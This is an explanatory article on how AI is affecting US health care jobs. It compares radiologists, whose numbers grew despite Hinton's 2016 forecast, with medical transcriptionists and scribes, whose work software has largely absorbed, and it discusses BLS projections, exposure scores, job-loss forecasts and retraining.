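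The US also has more than three million registered nurses. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects nursing to be among the occupations that add the most jobs by 2035. The Bureau expects employment of nurse practitioners to grow by 41%, faster than employment in any other occupation.

These projections depend on assumptions that AI could upset. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. It also assumes full employment in the final year, so its figures cannot show AI causing mass unemployment.

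The Bureau has been badly wrong about one of these occupations before. An archived edition of *Medical Transcriptionists* projected that jobs would grow 6%, from 95,100 in 2010 to about 100,700 in 2020. By 2025 the number had fallen to 42,000. This is a reason to be cautious about the 8% growth the Bureau now projects for records specialists, especially as it says that AI coding tools may affect demand for these workers.

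### What an exposure score measures

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began sorting occupations by how exposed they are to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains the method, which combines five sets of scores from outside researchers. Two sets are based on how people actually use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, with that use matched to work tasks or activities. The other three rate what AI could do in principle.

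One common approach asks whether an LLM could cut the time a task takes by at least half. A task counts fully if the LLM could do this by itself, and counts half if it would need extra software. Suppose a coder's job has ten equally important tasks, and an LLM could speed up four of them by itself and another four with extra software. The score would be:

(4 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.6

Cutting the time for a task in half still leaves a person with the other half, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that AI could do 60% of the work or that 60% of coders will lose their jobs.

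The Bureau ranks occupations on each set of scores, combines the ranks and sorts the occupations into four groups, from "low" to "very high", so an occupation's group depends on how it compares with others. The Bureau says the categories do not forecast job losses, and it lists several weaknesses. The three theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, so they understate what AI can do now. All five sources treat an occupation's tasks as independent, although a task that AI cannot do may delay the others.

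The consultancy PwC also measures exposure and places health in the middle of the eight sectors it compares. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that health job adverts worldwide fell by 5.4% in 2024 and rose by 7.5% in 2025. However, adverts don't directly measure employment, and an employer that can't fill a vacancy may advertise it more than once.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

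In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

Ten years later, there are more radiologists than there were when he spoke. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that their number had grown by about 10% over the decade. The American College of Radiology, their professional association, reports a 17.3% increase from 2014 to 2023. A recruitment site listed 7,469 openings in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.

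Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to a Medscape survey. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives an earlier average of $520,000, 48% above the 2015 figure. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was about a tenth.

Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage much worse. Training takes about five years, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, almost no new radiologists would have qualified since 2021. Roughly 1,000 qualify each year, so the country would now have about 5,000 fewer radiologists, a loss of around one in eight.

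Hinton has since said he was talking only about analysing images. That narrower forecast looks much better, given how well AI did in the breast screening trials. His mistake was to predict the future of the whole job from one of its tasks.

### Why demand for radiologists grew

The simplest explanation is that doctors order more scans. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. An ageing population needs more imaging, and some doctors order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* describes a study that found lower CT use in states that had reduced malpractice risk.

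Faster reading can also lead to more scans. Mousa reports that when a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Patients got their results sooner and doctors ordered more scans, so such gains did not lead hospitals to employ fewer radiologists. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using something more efficiently increases the total amount used.

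The shortage is partly due to limited supply. The American College of Radiology reports that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. At the 2022 rate, about 940 of 37,482 radiologists would leave each year. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, so more than three-quarters of the trainees would only replace radiologists who had left. High pay may therefore reflect a lack of radiologists as much as the limits of AI.

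Radiologists also do more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching.

The law and insurance favour having a person read scans. Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and Medicare pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Some malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

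### Whether these reasons still hold

Mousa also argued in 2025 that most radiology AI looked for a single finding in a single type of image, and often did worse outside the hospital that supplied its training data. The first point is quickly becoming outdated. Wu's *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that some systems now produce preliminary interpretations or suggest diagnoses. Thousands of radiologists already have an AI reporting tool from one company, according to Imaging Technology News' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Introduces AI-Native Reporting Platform Built for Radiology Workflows* (2026). WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new practices that are built around AI and claim to make radiologists more efficient, though these practices have an obvious interest in saying so.

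Having other tasks protects some radiologists' jobs better than others. Suppose a hospital radiologist spends 36% of her time reading scans, and AI halves that time. That frees 18% of her day, so she could handle about 22% more work, slightly less than the growth in case loads since 2018. But a reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read. If reading takes up 90% of their time, halving it would let them handle about 82% more scans, and demand would have to grow very fast to keep all of them busy.

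The legal barriers are still in place, but they protect the role more than the number of people in it. Medicare's rule requires a physician's final read but sets no minimum time for it. A radiologist who checks and signs an AI's draft in half the usual time would comply, and the hospital would need fewer radiologists for the same number of scans.

For now, the shortage gives radiologists some job security. The openings listed in May equal about a fifth of the radiologists enrolled in Medicare, although several adverts may describe the same vacancy. If AI makes radiologists faster, hospitals will probably leave some of these vacancies unfilled before they cut existing posts. The past decade is good evidence against forecasting job losses from test scores alone, but it is weaker evidence about the next decade, when the AI will be much better.

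### Why transcription was different

Transcriptionist jobs have been declining for much longer. Transcriptionists held close to 100,000 wage and salary jobs in 1999, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and many others were self-employed. The Bureau attributes the continuing decline to speech recognition and language software, which lets doctors document visits as they happen and each transcriptionist handle more work.

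More patients meant more work for radiologists because a physician still had to read each extra scan and take responsibility for the diagnosis. More dictation did not create a matching need for transcriptionists, because their job was to produce text and the software could do that too.

Herpfer says that a job won't go away until AI can do all of its tasks. That has been true of transcription, which now often consists of correcting drafts written by software, but the number of people doing the job has fallen by more than half. Their median pay rose from $32,900 in 2010 to $40,410 in 2025, but prices rose by nearly half, so pay fell by about a sixth in real terms.

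It isn't clear how much of this is due to recent AI. Ordinary speech recognition, doctors typing their own notes, and cheaper transcription companies abroad were reducing the work before ambient scribes existed.

At its peak, the human scribe programme at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) served about 100 clinicians, according to the physician Robert Wachter in *Will The AI Jobpocalypse Hit Healthcare?* Many of the scribes were students taking a year off before medical school. Thousands of UCSF doctors now use an AI scribe instead, at a fraction of the former cost.

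AI displaced human scribes at UCSF, but most of the doctors who use it never had a human scribe. The number of doctors with an AI scribe is therefore a poor estimate of the number of jobs lost. The human scribes came from a staffing company, so UCSF could stop using them without laying off any of its own employees.

### What makes a job vulnerable

These cases suggest that a job is easier to automate when it consists mostly of one task that an employer can separate from the rest of the work, its output is easy to check, the worker has little contact with patients, and the law does not require a licence. The ratings below are rough, and individual jobs vary.

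| Job | Mostly one task | Easy to check | Little patient contact | No licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human scribe | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Billing coder | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Medical secretary | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Radiologist | Depends on the post | No | Depends on the post | No |
| Bedside nurse | No | No | No | No |

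Medical secretaries are not licensed, but their work is varied. In one morning they may take a simple medical history, arrange a hospital admission and deal with an insurer. Wachter uses a comparison from the physician Spencer Dorn: a hotel can replace its doorman with an automatic door, but then it has no one to call a taxi or watch the entrance. Similarly, a clinic that automates its appointment line may lose the reassurance its secretary gave anxious patients.

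How easily AI's work can be checked affects health care jobs less than it should. A doctor may not notice what an AI note leaves out, but she has to sign the note whether AI or a human scribe wrote it, so replacing the scribe adds no checking cost to the hospital's budget. A licence doesn't fully protect a job either. Montefiore cut the posts of its utilization review nurses, who were licensed but worked with charts and insurers.

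### Forecasts of job losses

Wachter predicts that AI will eliminate hundreds of thousands of US health care jobs, but that very few doctors, nurses or allied health professionals will lose theirs over the next decade. Most of the losses would be among administrative staff. He points out that nurses do a lot of physical work, that malpractice law and billing depend on a responsible clinician, and that nurses' unions would resist cuts.

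Health care employs nearly 20 million Americans, so a loss of 300,000 jobs would be about 1.5% of the total. But it would be a large share of the workers at risk. Even if every transcriptionist and a quarter of records specialists lost their jobs, that would be only about 92,000 jobs. For Wachter to be right, AI would also have to displace many secretaries, billing clerks and call-centre staff.

The Bureau is more optimistic about some of these workers. Its projections from 2025 had medical secretary jobs growing by 4% because health care itself is growing, although it expects office and administrative occupations across the economy to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, partly because of AI. Wachter gives more weight to what AI can do, and the Bureau to how slowly employers have adopted technology in the past. The Bureau's record on transcription suggests Wachter is right, but Hinton's record on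 radiology shows that forecasts based on what AI can do can be wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence and the health workforce*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues that AI could relieve an overburdened workforce, but that roles will change and some functions could be automated. It discusses functions rather than whole occupations, and it is based on the views of medical associations, which represent doctors, who are less exposed to automation than clerks.

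Jeffery Talbert, who heads a university department of AI and health, argues in *Building an AI-Ready America*, testimony prepared for a US House committee, that AI is changing health care jobs, not eliminating them. He expects hospitals to need fewer people for some clerical work but more to install, test and supervise AI. Where employers do cut jobs, he expects them to do it gradually by not replacing people who leave.

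His evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He relies heavily on studies of ambient AI scribes, which measured doctors' workload and burnout but not what happened to human scribes. He also acknowledges that long-term evidence on displacement is limited. The new jobs are still scarce. PwC found that AI-related roles made up only 0.9% of health job adverts in 2025, the lowest share of any sector it studied.

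In *Is AI Coming for Healthcare Jobs?* (2026), the health workforce researcher Bianca Frogner lists physicians, pharmacists and nurses alongside medical assistants and coders as prime targets for AI tools. Being a target for these tools doesn't necessarily mean losing a job, but Wachter's confidence about clinicians depends on the law and on patients continuing to want a human. If Emanuel and his co-authors are right that AI alone will soon give better care, both the law and patients' preferences could change within Wachter's ten-year timeframe.

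### Why total employment hides losses

The Bureau expects private health care and social assistance to add more than 2.2 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, or about 220,000 a year. Transcription lost 53,100 jobs between 2010 and 2025, or about 3,500 a year. At the projected rate, the sector would add 3,500 jobs in about six days, so even the collapse of an occupation like transcription would barely affect the total.

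Overall growth in a profession can also hide losses in part of it. While the number of US radiologists was rising, the number who mainly treat children fell from 2,190 in 2016 to 2,032 in 2023, according to the American College of Radiology. AI may have had nothing to do with this decline.

An occupation can shrink while still hiring thousands of people. The Bureau projects 6,200 openings for transcriptionists each year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation, but it also expects the number of jobs to fall by about 190 a year. Employers could make that reduction without layoffs by leaving about 3% of vacated posts unfilled.

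Job losses are hardest to see when employers never create the jobs. Suppose the amount of coding work grows by 20% over the decade as the population ages. With no change in productivity, the US would need about 240,800 records specialists by 2035. If it employed the 216,300 that the Bureau projects, it would have about 24,500 fewer than that, even though the official count would show healthy growth.

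Even then, AI might not be the cause. Employers could have moved some of the coding to cheaper workers abroad, bought ordinary software or simplified their billing. A hospital with a tight budget may also cut staff first and then buy AI to handle the work. At other hospitals, insurers' new demands create jobs, as Medicare's prior authorization pilot did in Washington.

Employers' explanations don't establish how AI has affected health care jobs. The head of an AI start-up told Wachter that hospital executives promise their boards lower labour costs, then promise their staff that nobody will lose a job. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar hospitals that adopted the same tool at different times, if the hospitals reported contractors' hours and unfilled posts as well as layoffs.

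### Who bears the losses

The workers most at risk earn about the US median or less. Transcriptionists' median pay was about $10,600 below the median for all US occupations in 2025. Medical secretaries earned a median of $44,640 in 2024, also below the national figure. Records specialists earned $51,140 in 2025, about the national median. Most of these jobs don't require a bachelor's degree, so AI could remove some of the better office jobs open to people without one.

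Besides pay, people starting out could lose chances to learn. Some UCSF doctors told Wachter that they missed mentoring their human scribes, who got to watch medicine up close before training for it. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), a commentary by two people who run health training programmes, warns more generally that AI may take over the routine work that beginners have learned from.

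There is little evidence on whether retraining works for people who lose health jobs to AI. Wachter complains that Congress and the White House have barely discussed it. Radiologic technology is one promising field to retrain for. Technologists position patients and operate the scanners, and the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than expected for its size. Median pay there is about $142,000, and the job doesn't require a bachelor's degree.

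Jones describes an 18-month course at UCSF that trains the hospital's own staff, such as medical assistants, for this work. UCSF pays the cost of $15,000 per trainee and offers salary subsidies and flexible hours so that trainees can keep their jobs. The course took its first group only in 2026, so it has no long-term results yet. One hospital's programme can also train only a small share of the workers at risk.

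A course for a hospital's own employees would also miss many of the transcriptionists who most need help. About 30% of transcriptionists work in administrative and support services, which includes transcription companies and temporary staffing firms. Their median pay is $33,280, compared with $46,750 for transcriptionists in hospitals. When a hospital ends its contract with such a company, these workers are not entitled to a place on the course.
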